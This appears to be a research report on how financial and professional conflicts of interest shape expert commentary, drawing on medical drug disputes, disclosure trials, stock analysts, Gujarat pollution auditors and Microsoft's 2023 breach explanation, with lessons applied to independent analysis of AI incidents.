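The medical evidence on non-financial stakes is too thin to show how far devotion to a cause or a research field biases commentary. The review found one study, of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Panels that included a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77, which includes no difference. Radiologists also earn money from screening, so the study couldn't separate professional loyalty from financial interest.

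### Two disputes over drug harm

Calcium-channel blockers are drugs for high blood pressure. In 1995 researchers reported that patients taking them had more heart attacks than patients on older, cheaper drugs, and a long argument followed. For *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, Stelfox and colleagues (1998) collected articles on the controversy published between March 1995 and September 1996, classed each as supportive, neutral or critical of the drugs, and asked the authors about their finances. They found that 96% of supportive authors had financial ties to a company that made calcium-channel blockers, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critical ones.

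The second dispute concerned rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher for patients on the drug. *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone* (Wang, McCoy and colleagues, 2010) examined 202 articles that commented on the danger. Two reviewers who did not know about the authors' finances rated each article as favourable, neutral or unfavourable on the drug's heart safety. The researchers searched each article, its authors' other publications and the web for industry ties.

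Of the 31 authors who thought the drug did not raise the risk, 27 (87%) had ties to GlaxoSmithKline, compared with 13 of the 65 (20%) who thought it did. The shares with ties to any drug company were 94% and 28%. The other 84 authors were neutral. Of all 202 articles, 45% had an author with a financial conflict of interest.

The gap was at least as wide in letters, commentaries and editorials. Authors with GlaxoSmithKline ties wrote 19 of the 21 favourable pieces and 5 of the 35 unfavourable ones. Readers usually see the tie first and want to know what it implies about the opinion. Among the pieces that took a side, 19 of the 24 by authors with ties defended the drug, compared with 2 of the 32 by authors without them.

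Of the 90 articles with a conflicted author, 21 (23%) did not disclose the conflict, and three of those 21 included a statement that there were no conflicts. Fewer than half of the letters, commentaries and editorials had any conflict-of-interest statement. Wang and colleagues could count only the undisclosed ties they found, so the real number was probably higher.

A strong association between money and opinion does not show who was right, and in both disputes later evidence gave some support to the authors with industry ties. In the dispute over calcium-channel blockers, both sides were partly right. Medsafe (2000), New Zealand's medicines regulator, advised that longer-acting versions were safe in coronary disease, but that patients should not take short-acting versions of the most common type as their only treatment.

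The dispute over rosiglitazone took longer to resolve. According to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs, an FDA advisory board voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that the evidence pointed to increased risk. Two years later, a large trial requested by European regulators found no increase in heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. The FDA then asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to re-examine the trial's data independently, and *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that this confirmed the original findings. One trial does not rule out the risk indicated by 42 others, but the drug's defenders had a much better case than their financial ties would have suggested.

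### Which came first, the money or the opinion?

These figures could mean that money changed what the experts thought, but companies also have good reason to hire people who already like their products. Arthur Schafer, an ethicist writing for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), points out that Stelfox and colleagues could not establish whether the payments or the favourable views came first. Wang and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own results.

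A third explanation is that an author's speciality can lead to both the tie and the opinion. Endocrinologists treat diabetes, so they are more likely than cardiologists to work with companies that make diabetes drugs. They may also care more about controlling blood sugar, and cardiologists more about the heart. An endocrinologist could therefore have a tie to GlaxoSmithKline and a favourable view of rosiglitazone without either causing the other.

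In the calcium-channel dispute, experts with ties to rival companies were less critical than experts with no ties, according to Schafer. Every supportive author had a tie to some drug company, compared with 67% of neutral and 43% of critical authors. If each company were simply buying support for its own product, experts with ties to a competitor should have been harsher than those with no ties. The pattern is only partial evidence, but it fits a general sympathy with the industry better than payment for a particular opinion.

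The evidence on rosiglitazone is more mixed. Of the authors with ties to the makers of pioglitazone, its main competitor, 82% also had ties to GlaxoSmithKline, so Wang and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two. Yet authors with ties to pioglitazone's makers wrote 25 of the 29 articles that strongly recommended switching patients to it. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* also found that clinical trials gave less favourable results for a drug when a competitor sponsored them. Both patterns could occur among people with stakes in competing AI companies.

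None of this evidence can show how much of the association is due to payment. To find out, researchers would need to know when each payment began and what the author had written before it, or to compare what authors with and without conflicts of interest wrote about the same study. The coin-jar games assigned pay at random, so they show that money can change advice, but they tested students in a single session, not experts with reputations.

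The best remedy depends heavily on the cause. If money changes minds, removing it should improve what a given expert writes. If companies mostly pick people who already agree with them, each expert may be entirely sincere and would write much the same thing unpaid. The public would still get a skewed impression, because those experts have more funding, more invitations to speak and more reason to write. Readers would then be right to give less weight to the number of experts on one side, but have less reason to reject any particular expert's argument. The same applies when an AI company chooses its outside evaluators from people who already think well of it.

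### What readers do with a disclosure

In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether doctors discount industry-funded research. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* reports that they gave 269 US specialists in internal medicine summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. Each doctor saw three, which differed in how rigorous the trial was and in whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health, or nobody as the funder.

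The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. But they were less willing to believe and act on an industry-funded trial than an equally rigorous trial with a different funding label, even when the trial was large and careful. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard reports that this worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour should count for more than its funding.

The Incidental Economist defends the doctors on the grounds that readers cannot tell from a summary whether the sponsor withheld data, left other trials unpublished or had a ghostwriter produce the paper. If these things happen more often in industry research, it is rational to trust that research less even when the visible methods are good, but nobody knows how much less.

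Later trials with doctors found little or no discounting. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues showed each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real industry-funded trials, with the drug name removed. Some summaries named the funder, some also listed the authors' conflicts of interest, and some included neither. On a scale from 0 to 10, the doctors' confidence in the conclusions was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the funder and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the conflicts. Neither difference was statistically significant. The trial was only large enough to detect a big effect, so a small discount remains possible.

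Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) got a similar result in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, in which 395 Dutch psychiatrists each read a summary of a study of an invented antipsychotic drug. The average credibility score was 4.64 out of 10 with a notice of industry funding and 4.76 without one. Afterwards, the psychiatrists agreed strongly (8.0 out of 10) that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they had not applied this belief to the summary they read. They did rate the study 0.81 points lower when the drug did well, which suggests that positive results made them more suspicious than industry funding did.

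The studies' designs may explain part of the difference. Kesselheim's doctors each saw three summaries with different funding labels, so the contrast could have drawn their attention to funding. The French and Dutch doctors each saw only one summary. People usually read one account of an AI incident at a time, so the single-summary design is probably more realistic, and a short disclosure may have no effect.

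These doctors gave opinions about a summary, with no consequences for anyone, whereas peer reviewers' recommendations affect what a journal publishes. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial run within the normal review process of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The trial covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts over more than three years. Half of the reviewers received the authors' full conflict-of-interest declarations and half did not.

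Reviewers who saw the declarations rated the manuscripts' quality at 2.74 on average, on a scale of 1 to 5, and those who didn't rated it at 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had conflicts, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. Disclosure therefore did not lower ratings even for these manuscripts, and the small increase was not significant. The reviewers said that conflicts were important and believed that seeing them would affect their judgement, but when asked what rating they would have given in the other group, they gave almost the same one.

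UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that reviewers had no clear guidance on how to use the statements. This seems plausible, because a reviewer who learns that an author consults for a drug company still has to decide whether to recheck the statistics, ask for the raw data or lower the score, and how much to lower it.

Patients react differently again, because they have a relationship with the person making the disclosure. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) studied 1,903 patients at a large US academic hospital. All had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year, and a random selection received a letter disclosing the payments. Patients learned about the payments from the letters, but their trust in the doctor or the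 hospital did not change significantly. Describing the payments' risks or benefits made no significant difference either.

These trials suggest that readers don't reliably correct for an author's stake. Disclosing the stake sometimes lowers trust but often has no measurable effect. In the one trial where it clearly lowered trust, it did so for both good and bad research. None of the trials measured what doctors later prescribed, so the effect of disclosure on treatment is still unknown.

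### Payment registers and the conduct of experts

Journal disclosures depend on authors being honest about their finances. The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report certain payments they make to doctors and teaching hospitals each year, and the government publishes the reports in a searchable register called Open Payments. An editor can then compare an author's statement with a record that somebody else filed. Wang and colleagues had no such database, so they searched Google. People who want to check an AI commentator's consulting fees or shares mostly still have to do the same.

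A register of payments may be less useful to patients than to editors. News coverage has focused on the huge total and the minority of doctors who receive very large sums, which could make patients suspicious even of doctors who took nothing. But The Incidental Economist notes other research in which some patients trusted their doctors more after a disclosure. Neither reaction helps a patient judge whether a particular doctor's advice is biased.

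Disclosure might still be worthwhile if it made experts behave better. The trials above don't show whether it does, because researchers observed only the people receiving the disclosure, not the experts making it. The two drug disputes allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In 1998, Stelfox and colleagues found conflict-of-interest statements in 3% of articles. By the time of the rosiglitazone dispute, the figure had risen to 53%. Supportive authors were still far more likely than critical ones to have ties to the manufacturer (87% against 20%, compared with 96% against 37% in the earlier dispute).

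The drugs were different and the researchers found the ties in different ways, so the comparison cannot rule out a modest improvement. But it makes it unlikely that disclosure alone solved the problem. It also shows no clear sign that experts exaggerated more after disclosing their ties, which is what moral licensing would predict and what advisers did in several of the laboratory games.

### Barring conflicted authors

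Some journals go further and refuse certain articles from authors with conflicts. According to Nejstgaard and colleagues, as of 2020 *The New England Journal of Medicine* did not accept editorials or narrative reviews from anyone with a major financial conflict (more than $10,000). *The Lancet* did not accept commentaries or reviews from authors who owned relevant shares, worked for a relevant company or sat on its board. Applied to AI, the *Lancet* rule would stop a developer's staff and shareholders from writing commentary on its incidents but would still allow paid consultants to do so.

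Journals have been more lenient with original research. A comparison published by *The BMJ* shows that *The BMJ* and *PLoS Medicine* barred only research funded by tobacco companies. *JAMA* accepted industry-sponsored studies unless only the company's own statisticians had analysed the data. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, was stricter and refused funding from any company with an interest in a review's findings.

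Journals have good reason to treat commentary more strictly than research. Sceptical readers can check the methods and data in a research paper, but they mostly have to trust the judgement of whoever wrote an editorial. An incident analysis usually contains both research and commentary. A rule like *JAMA*'s would suit the reconstruction of events from a company's logs, which outsiders could repeat if they had access, while a rule like *The Lancet*'s would suit the part that assigns blame.

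The usual objection to excluding people with industry ties is that they are often the people who know most. *The New England Journal of Medicine* once barred editorialists and review authors with any financial interest in a relevant company, but relaxed the rule in 2002 because its editors were struggling to find enough suitable authors. This is evidence that strict rules make suitable authors harder to find, although it comes from editors explaining their own decision and does not show that the articles published afterward were better.

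The rosiglitazone figures suggest that finding writers without ties is not always difficult. More than half of the 202 articles came from authors with no ties that Wang and colleagues could find, although the study did not measure how much those authors knew. A more serious problem is that barring writers with ties can remove most of one side of an argument. Excluding everyone with a tie to GlaxoSmithKline would have eliminated 19 of the 21 opinion pieces that defended the drug and only 5 of the 35 that criticised it. The remaining pieces would have been almost unanimous on a question that later evidence reopened. The journals' actual rules are narrower and cover only some types of article, so they would have removed fewer pieces.

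Schafer thinks disclosure is plainly inadequate, and asks whether anyone would let judges own shares in private prisons as long as they declared them. The comparison is strong for whoever delivers the final verdict on an incident, but weaker for witnesses, since courts routinely hear from people with a stake in the outcome and let the other side question them. Editors could likewise publish a conflicted expert's evidence, or a signed reply, and give the main commentary to someone else.

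Some evidence suggests that excluding experts with conflicts of interest works. In 2008, the FDA tightened its rules on which conflicts committee members could have. In the review by Nejstgaard and colleagues, the one study that looked only at later meetings found a weaker link between conflicts and favourable votes than the three other studies did. The reviewers suggest that the new rules may be the reason, though other things could have changed in those years. There is less evidence for milder restrictions. Organisations such as the World Health Organization try to limit the number and role of conflicted authors on a guideline panel, but the review found no difference between documents where most authors had conflicts and documents where only a minority did. It had little data on this and could not examine whether a conflict matters more when the chair has it.

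Any such rule also depends on knowing who has a conflict. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. Three of the rosiglitazone articles declared no conflicts when their authors had them. An editor who trusted those declarations would have published all three even under the strictest rule.

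## Stock analysts and paid auditors

Stock ratings are easier to judge than medical opinions, which can take a decade to prove right or wrong. Anyone can look up how the shares performed after a rating, so financial researchers could test whether ratings from people with a stake were less accurate, as well as whether they were more favourable. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists went further by changing who chose and paid a group of pollution auditors, then comparing the auditors' figures with fresh measurements.

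### Analysts whose employer served the company

A large investment bank has two businesses that can give its staff conflicting incentives. One helps companies raise money, for example through an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. The bank that runs the sale is called the lead underwriter. The other business trades shares for investors, and its analysts publish ratings such as "buy", "hold" or "sell". An analyst can therefore advise investors on shares that the bank has just earned a fee for selling.

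*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) describes how strong analysts' incentive to favor their banks' clients could be. Analysts' pay depended partly on their reputation among professional investors and partly on the revenue they helped generate. Those who helped win underwriting work could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who did not. In surveys, about 75% of executives who had taken companies public said that the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in choosing an underwriter, so analysts had reason to please companies even before they became clients. In 1992, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a Morgan Stanley memo proposing a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

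Investors also had a plausible reason to trust these analysts more than others. An underwriter examines a company closely before selling its shares, so its analysts may know things that outsiders don't.

### What the shares did next

Michaely and Womack collected the ratings that analysts gave 391 companies in their first year of trading after US IPOs in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 new "buy" ratings, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. Only three ratings were "sell", and none came from a lead underwriter. They then compared the shares' returns with those of companies of similar size.

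| Average return relative to similar-sized companies | Lead underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the "buy" rating | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the rating | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Three months after | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| Six months after | +3.2% | +13.8% |
| Twelve months after | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year, the stocks recommended by underwriters' analysts trailed those recommended by other analysts by 18.4 percentage points. The gap was still 15.5 points after Michaely and Womack adjusted for company size, timing and industry. If the underwriters' analysts had known more and reported it straightforwardly, their picks should have done at least as well.

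Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, while other analysts recommended shares that had been rising. This suggests a motive, because a falling price embarrasses the bank that sold the shares, and a "buy" rating can support the price for a while.

Michaely and Womack checked whether underwriters employed worse analysts by comparing each bank's ratings of its own IPOs with its ratings of other banks' IPOs. At 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the shares of other banks' clients did better after a "buy" rating than those of its own clients. The same bank judged better when it had less at stake, so a lack of skill is not a convincing explanation.

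The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate is based on 214 ratings from two unusual years, the prices of newly listed shares swing widely, and the difference at six months was not statistically significant. Part of the gap may also exist because outsiders could ignore companies they had doubts about, whereas banks expected their analysts to cover clients.

### Were the analysts sincere?

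Analysts who rate a client too highly may believe what they write. Companies tend to hire the bank that values them most highly, so that bank's analysts may already think too well of the client. They may also cling to a view they formed while preparing the sale. But when Michaely and Womack wrote to 31 investment professionals, 23 of the 26 who replied thought that the analysts were protecting client relationships. Ten of the 13 bankers who replied agreed, and their replies are more interesting than the investors' because they reflected badly on the bankers' own trade. However, only 26 people replied in total, and some may have been repeating what they had read in the press.

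*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) uses a better test. Analysts often publish a rating and an earnings forecast for a company at the same time, and small investors follow the ratings but not the forecasts. An analyst who sincerely overestimates a company should be too optimistic in both, while one who is trying to influence small investors can inflate only the rating. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that inflating only the rating was common, and more common where analysts had more to gain.

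This partly fills a gap in the laboratory evidence, which revealed little about how professionals behave when they can deny being biased. Readers can sometimes try a rough version of the test on an AI company. If the company describes an incident one way in a blog post and another way in a court filing, where errors have more serious consequences, it probably doesn't believe both accounts.

### Which investors made allowances

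Share prices rose less after an underwriter's "buy" rating, which suggests that investors discounted it a little. The difference was only marginally significant, and later returns suggest that investors should have discounted the rating much more.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, examined which investors allowed for analysts' incentives. The figures here come from the working-paper version, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004), which tracked trading after 86,962 ratings of companies on the New York Stock Exchange between February 1994 and July 2001. The data did not identify traders, so the researchers treated trades under $20,000 as individual and trades over $50,000 as institutional. They classed an analyst as tied if the analyst's bank had helped to underwrite the company's IPO in the past five years or a later share sale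 in the past two.

The table shows each group's net buying on the day of the rating and the next trading day, in standard deviations from the norm for that group, company and year. A positive number means unusually heavy buying, and a negative number means unusually heavy selling.

| Rating | Large investors, no tie | Large investors, tie | Small investors, no tie | Small investors, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
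| Strong buy | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Buy | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Hold | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Only about 5% of all ratings were recommendations to sell, so "hold" was usually bad news, and large investors sold in response to it. They bought only after a "strong buy" from an analyst with no ties to the company. Small investors took the ratings literally and made no significant allowance for such ties.

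Small investors may not have known about the ties, which took effort to look up. But that can't explain why they missed the general bias toward positive ratings, since anyone who followed ratings could see that analysts rarely said "sell". Small investors also showed no preference for analysts at firms that never underwrote securities, even though those analysts' independence was easier to spot.

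The mistake seems to have cost them money. The more shares small investors bought, net of sales, after a rating, the worse those shares did over the following year. Large investors' trades showed no significant link of this kind. It is less clear how much investors lost because of the analysts' ties. Over a year, a portfolio that followed tied analysts returned over 13 percentage points less than one that followed other analysts, after a standard adjustment for market movements. But among companies that had all recently sold shares, the unadjusted returns were 11.5% for tied analysts and 13.8% for the others, a gap of about two points. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller gap is a reason not to put much weight on the larger one.

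*Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) is more reassuring. Agrawal and Chen measured conflicts by the share of an analyst's employer's revenue that came from investment banking and from brokerage, which also captured the pressure to please companies that were not yet clients. Analysts with larger conflicts gave more favourable ratings. But prices and trading volumes moved as if investors had allowed for the conflict, and returns over the next year did not depend on the size of the conflict.

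Both findings could be right. Institutions trade far larger sums than individuals, so prices can reflect their scepticism while individuals who trust the ratings still lose out. This fits Cain's expectation that experienced readers would handle conflicts of interest better. Similarly, an AI company's regulators and large customers may be suitably sceptical of its account of an incident, while the people its product harmed may trust it.

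### The 2003 settlement

After the dot-com crash, US regulators investigated whether banks had published biased research to please clients. Ten banks settled in 2003, agreeing to pay about $1.4 billion, and two more joined the Global Research Analyst Settlement in 2004. *Global Billion Dollar Settlement* records that five banks had also made undisclosed payments for research, so some opinions that appeared to come from outsiders had been paid for by banks.

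The settlement and its companion rules separated research from banking, so that bankers no longer had a say in analysts' pay and analysts no longer helped pitch for business. Firms had to disclose conflicts of interest in their research reports, along with the share of their ratings that were "buy", "hold" and "sell". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required analysts to certify that their reports gave their real views and to say whether anyone had paid them for a particular recommendation. For five years, each settling bank also had to buy research from at least three independent firms and offer it to customers.

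The rule on disclosing the share of each rating dealt with a weakness of ordinary disclosure. Readers who learn that an analyst's bank serves the company know only that the rating may be biased. If they also learn that the bank rates 80% of companies a "buy", they can see how little a "buy" means. An AI evaluator could publish a similar figure, such as how many of its reports have found serious fault with a client.

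*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared ratings before and after the reforms. Optimistic ratings became less common and more informative, meaning that share prices moved more when analysts issued them. Analysts whose banks had ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to rate it favourably, but they were still reluctant to rate it unfavourably.

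However, neutral and negative ratings became less informative as well as more common, and ratings as a whole became less informative. One likely reason is that many firms replaced a five-step scale with a three-step one, which leaves an analyst less room to express a view. Another is that a "hold" had been a strong warning when analysts seldom gave anything worse than a "buy", and it lost that meaning once it became routine. Removing bias from a source doesn't necessarily make it more useful, especially for readers who had already learned to correct for the bias.

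It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rules, because markets had also crashed and banks' research was a public scandal. In Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data, analysts were already changing before the settlement took effect. From late 1993 to the end of 2002, analysts tied to a company through a share sale issued 154 "sell" or "strong sell" ratings, 69 of them in 2002, when regulators were investigating and the first new rules were arriving. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the research and concluded that the settlement and related rules were "associated with" better recommendations, and a before-and-after comparison can't support a much stronger conclusion.

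The benefits may also have gone mainly to institutional investors, who probably needed them least. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* reports on a study of analysts' top picks twenty years after the settlement. The picks had improved for institutional investors but not for ordinary investors.

### How the rules stand now

On 5 December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the banks' remaining special obligations, and a federal court in New York approved. The former settlement banks now follow the same rule as other US brokers that publish research, Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. According to Cook in *Time to Move On*, the rule still forbids bankers to review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and forbids analysts to solicit banking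 business.

The main safeguard lost is chaperoning. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) explains that the settlement often required someone from the legal or compliance department to sit in when analysts and bankers talked. Rule 2241 instead lets each firm design its own barriers.

Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, defended the change in a statement republished by Markets Media. He blamed the settlement for a decline in research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies. Cook agrees that coverage has shrunk, but attributes this to several factors. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, warned that ending the settlement could corrupt analysts again. Cook answers with a case in which analysts at several settlement banks, and at a bank outside the settlement, improperly solicited work on the same IPO. The settlement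 hadn't stopped them, and FINRA punished them all under its own rules.

As FINRA's chief executive, Cook is defending its rulebook, but the example still shows that chaperones did not prevent this kind of misconduct. They may have deterred other conversations, which would leave no record. The rules may loosen further. FINRA's agenda for October 2026 includes a plan to "streamline" its research rules. It held a roundtable on the subject in January but has not yet made a formal proposal.

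### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Reforms of stock research took effect all at once and applied to whole firms, so nobody could compare similar analysts with and without them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) makes that comparison for environmental auditors. In Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor.

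The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the ordinary arrangement. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool of money.
- They sent a separate team to repeat a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

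In the repeat measurements, Duflo and colleagues found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (airborne dust and soot). Auditors working under the ordinary arrangement had reported only 7% of plants as over it, so they had passed at least 52 of every 59 violators. Their false readings clustered just below the limit. Poor equipment would have scattered the readings on both sides, so many auditors were probably choosing numbers that would pass.

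Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured, which is modest compared with the large differences between plants. The auditors had no power to fine anyone, so the plants presumably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on reports it could now believe.

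This is the best evidence in this report that changing an examiner's incentives changes what the examiner writes. Plants were randomly assigned to the new arrangement, so the difference can't be due to cleaner plants choosing stricter auditors. The researchers also compared the audit reports with measurements, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the reports' quality.

The experiment cannot show which change improved the audits. Random assignment alone might have been enough, because auditors who can't choose or keep their clients have little reason to please them. So might the repeat measurements, which made cheating risky regardless of who paid. The fixed fee might have mattered mainly because it covered the cost of doing the tests properly. The researchers would have needed more groups of plants, each receiving only some of the changes, to separate these effects. Comparing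 the two years gives some evidence about the effect of paying for accuracy, but by the second year auditors had also learned that the checks were real.

The changes in the Gujarat reform may also have worked only in combination. In Church and Kuang's laboratory game, disclosure and sanctions had little effect separately but together halved the bias in advice. Copying one part of the reform, such as a central fund without repeat checks, might therefore not deliver a proportionate share of the benefit.

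### Why it matters who selects and pays

As with drug companies' choice of experts, companies' choice of auditors can bias the record even when every auditor is honest. Suppose ten auditors all report what they believe, but some are quicker to call something a violation. If companies choose their own auditors, they will rehire the lenient ones and drop the strict ones, and after a few years lenient auditors will write most of the reports.

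Payment also puts pressure on individuals. An auditor who expects to lose a client over a harsh report has a reason to give that client the benefit of the doubt on close calls. This can happen without the client threatening anyone or even noticing.

Letting a company choose its examiner has some advantages, since the company can pick someone who understands its systems, and examiners have reputations to protect. But a reputation for accuracy wins an examiner work only if its clients want accuracy. A plant that only needs a passing report has no reason to pay extra for a careful auditor.

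Spindler's *Conflict or Credibility* defends conflicted stock research on different grounds. It argues that favourable ratings let companies pass on good inside news that securities law made too risky for them to publish themselves, and that promising such ratings committed banks to seek a higher price for the client's shares. The second benefit went to companies rather than to readers of the research. The claim about good news fits poorly with Michaely and Womack's finding that shares recommended by underwriters did worse than those recommended by other analysts.

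Removing the payment doesn't remove every stake. Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked separately at firms that never underwrote shares or bonds during the study. About 55% of ratings from these firms' analysts were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 57% for all analysts without a tie to the company and 72% for those with one. Another 8% were "sell", compared with 5% and 2% respectively. These analysts were more willing to criticise companies, but they still praised them far more often. Their firms could earn commissions when customers bought shares, and the analysts needed company executives to talk to them. Similarly, an AI evaluator paid from a central fund would still depend on the developer for logs and access to the model, unless someone could compel the developer to provide them.

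### From chimneys to AI incidents

A pollution auditor measures a defined quantity and compares it with a legal limit. Another team can repeat the reading at the same chimney soon afterwards. Across hundreds of plants, an occasional faulty instrument or unusual day matters little, and a regulator can see which auditors are consistently too generous.

An AI incident usually happens once, and two competent, unbiased teams could disagree about its root cause. Paying investigators for accuracy would be difficult, because nobody has a correct answer to check their analysis against. Paying them to agree with a second team might only encourage both teams to give the conventional explanation. Assigning investigators at random would also be harder than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could do the same job. Few people outside the leading AI developers can investigate those companies' systems,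 and many of the people who can own shares in the companies.

Some parts of an incident analysis can be checked again, like a pollution reading from a chimney. These include how many users the failure affected, when the first alert reached staff, and whether the model repeats the behaviour under the same conditions. A second team with the same logs and model could check a random selection of these answers, and examiners who knew this might be more careful with all of them. Repeat checks would be less useful for the verdict on the root cause, where an examiner can favour the company without getting any facts wrong. For that part, assigning examiners at random and paying them centrally may matter more, because both reduce their reason to favour the company.

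## Microsoft's account of its 2023 email breach

Outsiders usually have to rely on a company's own account of what caused a failure inside its systems. In September 2023, Microsoft explained how hackers had obtained one of its most sensitive secrets. Six months later, it admitted that it had found no evidence for a central part of that explanation. The breach did not involve AI, but it is unusually well documented because a government board questioned Microsoft between the two statements and published the answers.

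### How the intruders read the email

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government got into email accounts at 22 organisations and the personal accounts of more than 500 people. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) names the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China among the victims. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

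When someone signs in to web email, the provider's identity system issues a token, which the mail server accepts in place of a password. The system signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. Tokens signed with that key should not have worked for government or business accounts, but a flaw in the mail system allowed them to.

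The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox activity, using detailed logs that came only with a premium licence. Few if any other victims had bought those logs, and Microsoft could not supply past logs to customers who had not been paying for them. Most victims therefore depended heavily on Microsoft to tell them what had happened.

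### The crash-dump explanation

Microsoft disabled the key in late June but still had to explain how Storm-0558 got it. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), a blog post of 6 September, gave this sequence:

1. In April 2021 a system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a crash dump, a saved copy of the failed program's memory.
2. Crash dumps should leave out keys, but a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of events inside a program) let the key into this one.
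3. The dump ended up in a debugging area on the company's internet-connected network, where security scans failed to notice the key.
4. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that area.

Microsoft wrote that its "technical investigation has concluded". It acknowledged having no logs of the theft itself and called theft from the dump "the most probable mechanism". But it presented the key's presence in the dump as a finding, and said that it had since corrected the race condition and the scanning failures. Even a careful reader who doubted that the hackers took the key from the dump had no reason to doubt that it was there.

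Some press reports left out the hedge. iTnews' *Crash log exposed Microsoft Outlook keys to threat actor* called the key in the dump and the engineer's account "the root cause", and ITPro's headline, *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US State Department hacks*, presented the explanation as fact.

The explanation also looked candid. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* counted six security mistakes that Microsoft had addressed in the post. Such admissions deserve less weight if the company would otherwise have had to admit something worse. Admitting to a chain of specific accidents, all since fixed, was probably less embarrassing than admitting that it didn't know how the key had got out.

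Only Microsoft could search its crash dumps for the stolen key, but outsiders could check some of its other statements. After Microsoft's first posts in July, the security company Wiz worked out that the key could have forged access tokens for many more kinds of application than Microsoft had described. Wiz sells cloud security, so it had a stake in the answer, but other specialists could examine its reasoning.

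### What Microsoft told the board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reviewed major cyber incidents for the US Department of Homeland Security. This was its third review, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*, a web page from CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. The department announced the review on 11 August 2023, so when Microsoft published the crash-dump explanation, it knew outsiders would be examining the breach.

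| Date | Microsoft's public account | What Microsoft told the board |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 | The key leaked in a crash dump | |
| November 2023 | Unchanged | The post is inaccurate, and no evidence shows a dump with the key in it |
| 5 March 2024 | Unchanged | An update will come "in the near future" |
| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft has not found a dump containing the key | |

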